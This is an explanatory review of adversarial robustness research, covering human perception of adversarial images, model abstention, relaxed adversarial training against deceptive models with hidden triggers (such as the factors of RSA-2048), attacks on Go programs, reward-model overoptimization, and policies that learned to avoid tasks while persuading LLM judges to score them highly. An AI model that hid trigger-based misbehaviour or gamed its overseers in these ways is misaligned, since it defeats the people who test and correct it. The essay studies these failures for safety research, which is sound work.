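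Images that people label differently are easy to make. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits by steering a diffusion model towards two labels at once, so that one classifier would label an image a 3, for example, and another would label it a 7. They then had 246 people label 19,943 images, with about six answers per image, and the answers varied on more than half of the images. Participants had to choose a digit, so some of the variation may come from guesses about unreadable images. But in most cases people chose one or both of the digits that Wei and colleagues had aimed for.

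Wei and colleagues also adjusted a classifier to imitate each of 18 participants, then generated images meant to make two of them give different answers. The share of images on which one person chose one intended digit and the other person chose the other, whichever person chose which, rose by only about 3 percentage points. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 percentage points. These gains are small, but the classifiers had learned from only about 500 answers per person.

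Many papers on unrestricted attacks never ask people to judge the images. *SCOOTER* reports that other papers rely on automated scores that predict human perception poorly, and that no earlier human study was large and careful enough to give statistically significant results. In its own study, 346 participants judged whether images looked modified. None of the six attacks tested, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, could produce images that passed as unmodified. Whether an image looks modified is a separate question from what it shows, but the result is a reason not to trust an attack paper's assumptions about what people will see.

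### Pictures made to mislead people

A panel of people is less reliable as a source of correct answers if attackers can optimize pictures to mislead it. Attackers cannot compute gradients through a person's brain, but they can optimize pictures to fool a network that responds to pictures in similar ways and hope the same pictures also mislead people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, did this with ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, and changed pixels by 32 brightness levels. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on unaltered ones or on pictures with the same pattern added upside down, so the effect did not come from added noise alone.

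In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. More than half the time, they chose the answer that the attack favoured. With unlimited time, however, people could generally still recognize the original object.

Later experiments found some effect even without a time limit. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This shows that people are sensitive to the changes, but not that they would mislabel the picture, because both versions still plainly showed the original object.

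The strongest results come from attacks on adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and let them choose among nine kinds of animal. When pictures were altered by attacking a robust network with an L2 budget of 30, people's answers differed from the original label about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Attacks on an ordinary network with the same budget had almost no effect on people. The budget is small compared with the distance between two photographs, but well above what is usually used to test classifiers. Spread evenly over the picture, it would change each pixel's color values by about 20 levels out of 255.

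*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes the claim that people and networks respond to adversarial images in the same way. It found that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from participants making educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, with only a few answers to choose from. When the researchers controlled for this, agreement fell almost to chance. This is a good reason for caution about studies with two possible answers. It is less convincing against Gaziv and colleagues' result, because their participants had nine options and hardly responded to equally large changes made with an ordinary network.

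These findings also help explain Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images. An attack on a fragile network can succeed with a pattern that means nothing to people, so the original label is still correct. Such patterns don't work on a robust network, so the attack has to add something that resembles the wrong object. As defences improve, a fixed perturbation budget may therefore become a less reliable guarantee that the original label still applies.

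If everyone sees a dog in an altered picture of a cat, it may have become a picture of a dog, so it is unclear whether the people in these experiments made mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues object to defining a mistake as a departure from human judgement, since people could then never be wrong. Whether a number is prime, for example, does not depend on what people say about it. But an altered picture is no longer a photograph of a real scene, so its true class is hard to determine. Elsayed and colleagues treated the original label as correct because people with more time still agreed with it. They conclude that anyone who wants to fool people who have no time limit will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

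The correct label for a handwritten digit is probably just the digit people see. But people's judgement can be wrong when the label stands for a fact about the world, such as whether a patient has a tumour. If a scan is altered so that both the doctor and the model miss a real tumour, a panel of doctors will wrongly report that the model was right.

### Leaving out ambiguous inputs

One remedy is to test only on inputs whose correct answer is beyond dispute. Song and colleagues chose digits and the apparent gender of faces partly because these are less ambiguous than CIFAR-10's categories. *SCOOTER*'s definition assumes that each original image has exactly one correct label, because otherwise an attacker could claim success by pushing the model from one valid label to another. Brown and colleagues made a dataset of birds and bicycles and kept only pictures that all their labellers found obvious.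 They acknowledge that models may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks.

Removing doubtful images can change a score considerably. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate of human accuracy rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, those images came from an attack on one network. An attack on a new network would make different images invalid, so people would have to check the new images too.

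Restricting tests to unambiguous inputs is a reasonable way to find out whether a model makes inexcusable errors. But it provides little evidence of how the model will behave in use, where it cannot refuse to receive ambiguous inputs and an attacker may deliberately choose them. A spammer, for example, has an incentive to write an advertisement that could pass for a newsletter. Someone also has to decide which inputs are unambiguous, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

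### Letting the model abstain

The other remedy is to let the model decline to answer. In Brown and colleagues' proposal, a model may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and only a confident wrong answer counts against it. Their example is a home assistant that is unsure who should receive a private message and asks its owner to confirm the name. Abstaining is a sensible response to a picture that could be either a bird or a bicycle, and it gives an image classifier something like Christiano's wide safety margin.

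A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so Brown and colleagues require models to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly. Models may abstain on every adversarial image, so one could pass by refusing to label anything unusual, including a clear photograph of an upside-down bicycle. That would be a real advance in safety, since current classifiers often make blatant errors with high confidence, but it would not show that the model could recognize objects in unfamiliar conditions.

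Whether abstaining is safe depends on what happens next. A home assistant loses a few seconds by asking a question, but a car at full speed has to act even if it cannot tell what is ahead. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can also succeed by repeatedly making the model abstain. If the model passes doubtful cases to people, the attacker can try to mislead them instead.

The decision to abstain is also part of the model, so an attacker can search for inputs on which the model should have abstained but did not. Training a model to keep its answer throughout a large perturbation budget could make this worse. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 within that budget, the model may confidently answer 3 instead of abstaining. A tester still needs to know the correct answer to show that a confident answer is wrong, unless the output would be unacceptable for any input.

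## Defining failure by the output instead of the input

Some outputs are unacceptable whatever the input was, such as a chatbot's explanation of how to make a nerve agent. If developers can name such outputs, they can count every input that produces one as a failure, as Ziegler and colleagues did with story continuations in which someone got hurt. Testers then have to judge outputs instead of labelling inputs, and some outputs are easier to judge than others.

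Rando and colleagues use this difference to explain why research on images needed a perturbation budget and research on language models mostly doesn't use one. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the classifier changes its answer, but the new answer is correct, so the attack fails. A perturbation budget rules out such replacements. Weapon instructions from a language model are harmful however the request is worded, so there is no original meaning to preserve and no obvious reason to limit the wording.

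If failure is defined by the output, the attacker can change the model as well as the input. Retraining an image classifier to make mistakes is trivial and would teach its designers nothing. But an attacker who wants weapon instructions from a language model can retrain it or delete parts of it, and the instructions are just as dangerous if the model loses its other abilities. Some researchers therefore try to build models that stay safe even when an attacker retrains them.

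When any input is allowed, defences are hard to compare because each is scored only on the attacks its testers happened to try. Attacks are also harder to search for, because an attacker cannot change words by small amounts and harmfulness has no gradient to follow. Attack programs often aim for a substitute, such as making the model begin its reply with "Sure, I can help you with that". In 2025 Rando and colleagues reported that human experts still found better attacks than these programs did.

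### What counts as acceptable behaviour

Christiano's acceptability requirement applies the same idea to everything a model does. A definition of acceptable behaviour is useful only if people would be satisfied with any model that always behaves acceptably and does its job well on average, and if requiring acceptable behaviour does not make the job much harder to learn.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, adopted this definition in 2019. He suggested that acceptability might include not deceiving people and not resisting correction. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting are both acceptable.

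Whether an output is acceptable can still depend on the input. A command that deletes a folder is fine if the owner asked for it but may be a disaster if the owner asked for a backup. The claim that some outputs are wrong in every context fits dangerous instructions better than it fits the actions of an AI agent. For agents, someone has to judge the action together with the situation, as Christiano's overseer does.

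Developers could simply reward acceptable behaviour during training, along with good performance. Hubinger calculated how little assurance this would give. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on all n steps of its training and will act m times in use, with the same unknown chance of failure each time. If every value of that chance was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in use is

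$$P = \frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million faultless training steps, the probability of at least one bad act is about 1% for a model that acts 10,000 times and about 50% for one that acts a million times. If lasting harm takes two bad acts, its probability over 10,000 actions is about 0.01%.

The formula assumes that inputs in use resemble those in training, and a deceptive model might look for differences between them. Even if it found none, it could misbehave at random, and the first occasion might come after training. If it misbehaved at the rate that made this most likely, the probability of misbehaviour in use would be almost the same, m/(m + n).

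### Situations that nobody can construct

Christiano's adversary may be unable to produce an input that depends on future events or on a calculation nobody can do. In relaxed adversarial training, it can instead supply a pseudo-input, which is a description of the situation. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in such a situation, and training penalizes the model if it would.

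Some descriptions would make the game impossible to win. Christiano wanted to allow "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model behaves well in situations defined by its behaving badly. Hubinger thought it might be awkward to enforce such a rule, and also wanted likely situations to count for more than unlikely ones. The revised penalty multiplies two probabilities:

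$$L_M = P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

where M is the model and α is the adversary's pseudo-input. P(α) is the probability that an input in actual use fits the description, and the second factor is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. A description of a situation in which any model would go wrong does little damage to the score if the situation almost never arises.

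Suppose a model has only two faults. It nearly always misbehaves when its input contains a certain secret number, and it very occasionally gives dangerous medical advice.

| Pseudo-input | Share of inputs in use | Chance of unacceptable behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input contains the secret number | 1 in 100 million | 90% | 9 in a billion |
| Someone asks for medical advice | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 million | 2 in a billion |
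| Any input at all | All | 11 in a billion | 11 in a billion |

An adversary limited to the first two descriptions would choose the secret number. If the model handled a billion inputs, it would misbehave about 11 times, nine of them because of the number. The penalty for a description counts only the failures that fit it, so it cannot exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving, and it equals that total when the description covers every failure.

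The description "any input at all" always achieves this, but it doesn't help the overseer, who still has to work out the figure of 11 in a billion. An overseer who is told about the secret number knows what to look for in the model. Hubinger accepted that someone has to do this work. The adversary can do most of it by finding an informative description, or the overseer can do it by estimating the probability directly.

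Hubinger's overseer is a stronger version of the model, perhaps the model combined with human help and more computation. It should be able to recognize every trigger that the model can recognize. It can ignore triggers that the model cannot recognize, because they cannot affect what the model does. The overseer needs to understand how the model would react to a triggering input, but it does not need an example of one.

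If a model were deceptive, it would also be deceptive as an overseer. Hubinger therefore proposed having an earlier version of the model, from before any deception could have begun, check the later versions. If developers had saved 1,000 versions and the fault persisted once it appeared, the overseer could find the first bad version in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range. The developers would then retrain from just before that point.

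A model also cannot pass by being too complicated to judge. The overseer starts out uncertain and assigns a low probability of misbehaviour only if it understands the model well enough to rule misbehaviour out. This could exclude good models that the overseer doesn't understand well enough. The proposal needs a capable, acceptable model that is transparent enough for the overseer to tell that it is acceptable. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition, and thought the approach had little chance of working without methods for making models this transparent.

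One reader objected that training a model to satisfy the overseer might produce a model that merely looks acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the overseer's signal only has to work until a model becomes deceptive. He hoped to use the signal to enforce some simpler property that rules out deception. This approach is unlikely to work if the problem is noticed late.

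### A password that testers cannot guess

Christiano's example of an input that no adversary could construct uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Recovering two primes from their product is much harder than multiplying them. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but someone given only 8,633 must search for the factors. For a 617-digit product, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but the search has so far been infeasible.

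A deceptive model could behave perfectly until its input contained the two factors of RSA-2048. Testers could not produce such an input, so ordinary adversarial training would never expose the model. But someone will probably publish the factors eventually, and they could then appear in the model's input during normal use. With a pseudo-input, the adversary only has to say "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer has to recognize that the model would treat this as a signal to misbehave.

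According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attempts to factor such numbers, RSA-2048 was still safe as of 1 December 2026. The largest such number publicly factored had 896 binary digits, and the site estimates that RSA-2048, which has 2,048, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic set that record in September using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors.

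On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The announcement was not a published factorization of RSA-2048, but a company that could privately factor the number could use the factors in its own tests before they reached a deployed model any other way. This trigger could therefore be within reach of some testers but not others.

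Hubinger also suggested a trigger that seemed harder to produce, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Testers know that RSA-2048 has factors, so they can be sure a triggering input exists even if they can't write it. But in 2019 nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, so an adversary could not have demonstrated that the model would fail on some real input.

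That changed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines and several independent programs had checked the result.

A tester can now show a model the actual proof. The proof's seventeen million lines probably won't fit in a single prompt, but an AI agent could open the files and run a proof checker. If the agent then misbehaved, it would have failed an ordinary test, and nobody would need a pseudo-input to describe the failure.

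But the public got the proof at the same time as the testers, so a model already in use with this trigger could have encountered it before anyone thought of running the test. A test that becomes possible only when the triggering event happens can protect later models but may be too late for current ones.

The proof also shows how hard it is to estimate P(α). In 2019, developers could reasonably have assumed that a proof which had eluded mathematicians for 160 years would hardly ever appear in a model's input. If the share of inputs containing or citing it rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, the penalty for this trigger increases a millionfold, even though the model has not changed. Developers who approved the model based on the earlier estimate would have to reconsider.

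The proof is a less convenient trigger than the factors of RSA-2048. A model can check the factors by multiplying them, but it cannot quickly check millions of lines of proof, so it might rely on a news report instead, which testers could have faked in 2019. The most worrying triggers are those that a model can verify with little computation and a tester cannot forge. A deceptive model could still choose from many unsolved problems with short, checkable answers.

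### Innocent prompts and unsafe pictures

Most tests of unacceptable outputs concern more ordinary harms. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from five models, and submitted any they considered unsafe, which could mean sexually explicit, violent, hateful or based on a stereotype. For example, a prompt for a "sleeping horse in ketchup" could produce what looked like a dead horse in blood. The prompt "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory" produced a bloody picture, apparently because the models tend to ignore words like "nothing".

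Between July and October 2023, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. Five professional raters judged each pair, and the participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. This scoring avoids a choice between requiring a majority and requiring a unanimous vote, and it gives the most points to the clearest cases.

The contest counted a harmful output as a failure only if the prompt was safe. This requirement addresses an objection by Rando and colleagues to counting every input that leads to harmful text. An attacker could write "please repeat" followed by a harmful passage, and the model would produce an unacceptable output without revealing any new weakness. Likewise, someone who asks an image generator for a bloody corpse and gets one has found a missing filter but not a surprising failure.

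Counting only failures on safe prompts more than halves the total. In about 70% of the submissions, fewer than three raters called the picture safe. Only about 31% of the submissions meet that condition and also have a prompt that at least three raters called safe. The lower figure depends on which prompts count as safe, and the raters were less consistent about prompts than about pictures. One participant supplied more than a third of all the submissions, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often image generators fail in general.

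The raters also disagreed with the participants about what was harmful. Participants marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three raters saw explicit content in 769. Participants marked 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but only three pictures were marked this way by at least three raters. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly influence what they recognize as a stereotype. They also note that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants, so the raters may have missed real harms as well as rejecting doubtful ones.

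Some of the harms were not visible in the picture. One prompt asked for a Jewish person eating a cheeseburger, which Jewish dietary law forbids. Someone who saw only the image might see a person having lunch, because the objection depends partly on the prompt, which identifies the person as Jewish.

Rando and colleagues give the vagueness of "harmful" as a main reason why jailbreaks are harder to study than attacks on image classifiers. Early researchers searched the model's reply for certain phrases, and later ones used another language model to judge it, which makes the definition of harm depend on one more fallible model. People without the relevant expertise often can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work either. If the instructions wouldn't work, the model has arguably failed to help the attacker, even though it didn't refuse.

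Defining failure by the output is easiest when people recognize the harm on sight, as with explicit pictures. It works much less well for stereotypes or technical instructions, where it can be unclear whether an output is harmful, just as it can be unclear which label an input should have. A developer who can tolerate rejecting all doubtful outputs may not have to resolve this ambiguity.

### A game in which refusing loses

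A chatbot that refuses every request would pass any test that checks only for unacceptable outputs, as would an image classifier that always abstains. Christiano's definition therefore also requires good average performance, but there is no agreed way to measure this for a general-purpose chatbot. Rando and colleagues point out that a chatbot's usefulness depends on the user and the context.

The board game Go avoids most of these difficulties. The rules determine who has won, so no panel has to judge the result, and a player who declines to move will lose. Programs such as KataGo are far stronger than any human, so a loss to a weak opponent is a clear failure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo played at superhuman strength, although it did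 not play Go well in general.

Even here, the first version of the attack caused a dispute about what counts as winning. It got KataGo to end the game early, with stones still on the board that human players would have agreed to remove. KataGo lost under the experiment's computer rules, but critics said it would have won under the rules people normally use. The later attack does not depend on this difference in rules. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

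KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this and two other defences by training a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
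| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against existing attacks, but none held up against a new attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of the trick but not the trick in general, much like the classifier in Dunn and colleagues' experiment that newly trained generators kept fooling.

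These results count against the idea that vague definitions are the main obstacle to robustness. Go has an exact definition of failure, unlimited automatic testing and a defender that plays better than any person, and the defences still failed. The exact definition did help a lot, because it made the failures obvious once new attackers had played against the defences. A weak chatbot defence, by contrast, can look good for a long time because its testers disagree about what counts as harm.

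However, losing a game of Go is not quite an unacceptable output in Christiano's sense. KataGo has to choose good moves throughout to win, so it cannot keep the wide safety margin Christiano describes.

### Does more time to think help?

Clear definitions may matter more for models that can reason about what they are supposed to do. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers varied how much reasoning the models could do, and did not train them to resist the attacks.

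On tasks with a clear correct answer, more reasoning usually helped the model resist attacks. In one task, the model solved a mathematics problem while the attacker added text meant to make it give a particular wrong answer. As reasoning time increased, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. On more ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether a request broke a policy against misuse, some attacks kept working. Extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but if the rule leaves room for interpretation, an attacker can look for a request that seems to be allowed.

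The clear and ambiguous tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clarity. The models are old, and the attackers had not had years to adapt to them. But the pattern separates two properties that are easy to confuse: whether the standard for a correct answer is unambiguous, and whether it depends on the input. The defence worked best on mathematics problems, even though their answers depend entirely on the input, just as a photograph's label does. Being able to check its answer against an unambiguous standard seems to have helped the model, whether or not that standard depended on the input. To provide such a standard for the misuse policy, the developers would first have to agree on what the rule forbids.

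## Does optimizing against a learned model amount to an attack?

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model when they cannot write down what makes an answer good. People choose which of two answers they prefer, and developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. This training searches for high-scoring answers, including ones that the reward model overrates, even though nobody involved wants the reward model to fail. If such answers count as adversarial examples, a developer who uses RLHF attacks the reward model in every training run.

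### Why the winner is overrated

Selecting outputs by a learned score also selects the score's errors. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality X plus an error Z. The winner probably has unusually high quality and also an unusually large error in its favour, because both raise the score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

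$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and error are equally spread, half of the winner's expected score is error. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 answers has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected quality of only about 1.8. Selecting by true quality would raise the expected quality to about 2.5. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of the winner's expected score is quality.

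This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. The example above is regressional Goodhart, as is choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody manipulates the measure on purpose.

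With independent normal errors, selection is inefficient but harmless, since a higher score still means higher expected quality. Rare, very large errors can make it harmful. The website staff who tried 5,000 advertisements were almost certain to choose a misleading one. Similarly, the more answers a reward model scores, the more likely its top-scoring answer is to be badly overrated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that if very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, then among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with lower quality.

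### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, optimized answers against a proxy, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

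They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters in small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely. For both, they measured how far the optimized policy π had moved from the original policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

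where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y. If a policy gives only answers that made up 1% of the original's output, each now 100 times as likely, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

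$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it fades. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
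| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, choosing among ten answers already achieves nearly three quarters of the greatest possible gain, and going well past the peak reduces the gain only slightly at first. The proxy score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

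Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

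Normally distributed, independent errors in the proxy could not have made the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could. Because their gold model defines what is correct, the experiments leave out errors in human judgement.

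### Designs that only look good

Engineers and biologists meet the same problem when they have records of past experiments but cannot cheaply run new ones. They can train a network f̂ on the records to predict how well a design will work, and then improve a design x by following the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x \hat f(x_t)$$

where η is the step size. This is the calculation behind a gradient attack on an image classifier, with predicted performance in place of the loss and no perturbation budget. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, observed that it easily finds designs that "fool" the network into predicting a high value.

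One study compared methods on seven tasks by testing each method's 128 most promising designs and reporting the best score. For the body of a four-legged simulated robot, plain gradient ascent scored 0.293, while the best recorded design scored 0.565. For a second robot, it scored 0.874, slightly below the best recorded design at 0.884. It beat the best recorded design on the other five tasks, including superconducting materials, where it raised the score from 0.399 to 0.518, and DNA sequences that bind to a particular protein, where it raised the score from 0.439 to 0.977. Optimizing a learned objective can therefore work very well, but someone who sees only the predictions cannot tell whether it has.

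Their remedy resembles adversarial training. During training, they run 50 steps of gradient ascent from recorded designs and add a penalty to the usual prediction error:

$$c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

where D is the recorded designs, μ is the designs that the ascent produces, and c sets the weight. The penalty lowers predictions for the designs that an optimizer would find and raises them for designs that somebody has tested. This was the only method to beat the best recorded design on all seven tasks, though on the DNA task it scored 0.945, slightly less than plain gradient ascent.

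Trabucco and colleagues consider the similarity to ordinary adversarial examples superficial. Training can defend an image classifier by teaching it to give nearby images the same label, but a small change to a design can alter how well it works, and nobody knows the correct score for an untested design. Their method doesn't need that score because it scores unfamiliar designs conservatively, much as Christiano's wide safety margin lets a system refuse doubtful actions.

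### How fragile are reward models?

Reward models also fail under edits that should not change which answer they prefer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to questions and pairs of answers, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, and checked whether reward models still preferred the better answer. An edit might make an answer slightly worse, but the same edit to both answers should not change their order. Several leading models lost much of their accuracy, and some edits pushed them below random guessing. On mathematics problems, changing only the format of the final answers could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

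Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On ordinary chat questions, the average loss of accuracy under the edits fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, and the model also became more robust to kinds of edits it had not been trained on. Accuracy on unedited chat questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, a smaller drop than image classifiers show when they are trained for robustness.

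People designed these edits in advance, without searching for a particular model's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for such weaknesses. This adversary received the most reward for answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model, standing in for a human judge, scored very low. People who checked samples agreed that the target had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on which of three leading reward models was attacked. The largest had 340 billion parameters, and many of the answers it overrated had obvious defects.

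Adding about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers made the reward model more robust. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but their best quality rose only slightly in the tests with a gold model. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and it misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate.

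### Judges that share a weakness

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, especially when no simple program can check an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and Yu, 2025) found that such judges accepted some nearly empty answers as correct up to 80% of the time, even when they had the right answer for comparison. Retraining made judges much more robust to these answers.

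More capable judges can hide the problem without removing it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. When the training judges scored without reasoning first, their scores for the policies rose while the gold judge's fell, as Gao and colleagues had found. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores also rose, to a very high level.

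When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the proper response. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular public benchmark. On that benchmark's creative writing questions, a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, and ranked above several leading models of the time. The researchers had already added rules to the judges' instructions to guard against answers written to get high scores.

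The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's chains of reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. That cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled. The result also shows that a falling gold score can reveal overoptimization only if the gold judge does not share the proxy's errors, which limits the gold-and-proxy method.

### An overseer as a target

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, drew a general conclusion from such weaknesses in 2023. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper models to train or check it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that these plans fail if the main system can exploit its helpers. When the helper is an overseer whose score the main system learns to maximize, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective, which creates an "inherently adversarial relationship"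 between the two. FAR.AI rated the risk for five ways of using a helper:

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the system during training | Medium | High | High |
| People with AI assistance score the system during training | Medium | High | High |
| The system imitates demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
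| An imitator improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| A tool audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, but the incentive column follows fairly directly from how each method works. A system that imitates demonstrations gains nothing from an output its helper would overrate. An auditing tool provides no training signal. However, some pressure returns if developers respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, because the system has several chances to pass.

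FAR.AI's experience with Go suggests that an overseer may not be safe even if it is much more capable than the system it trains. The adversary that beat KataGo began with no knowledge of the game and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version that had some protection. Finding one weakness can be far easier than learning to play well. Liu and colleagues' policy, which fooled a judge many times its size, is an example closer to AI oversight.

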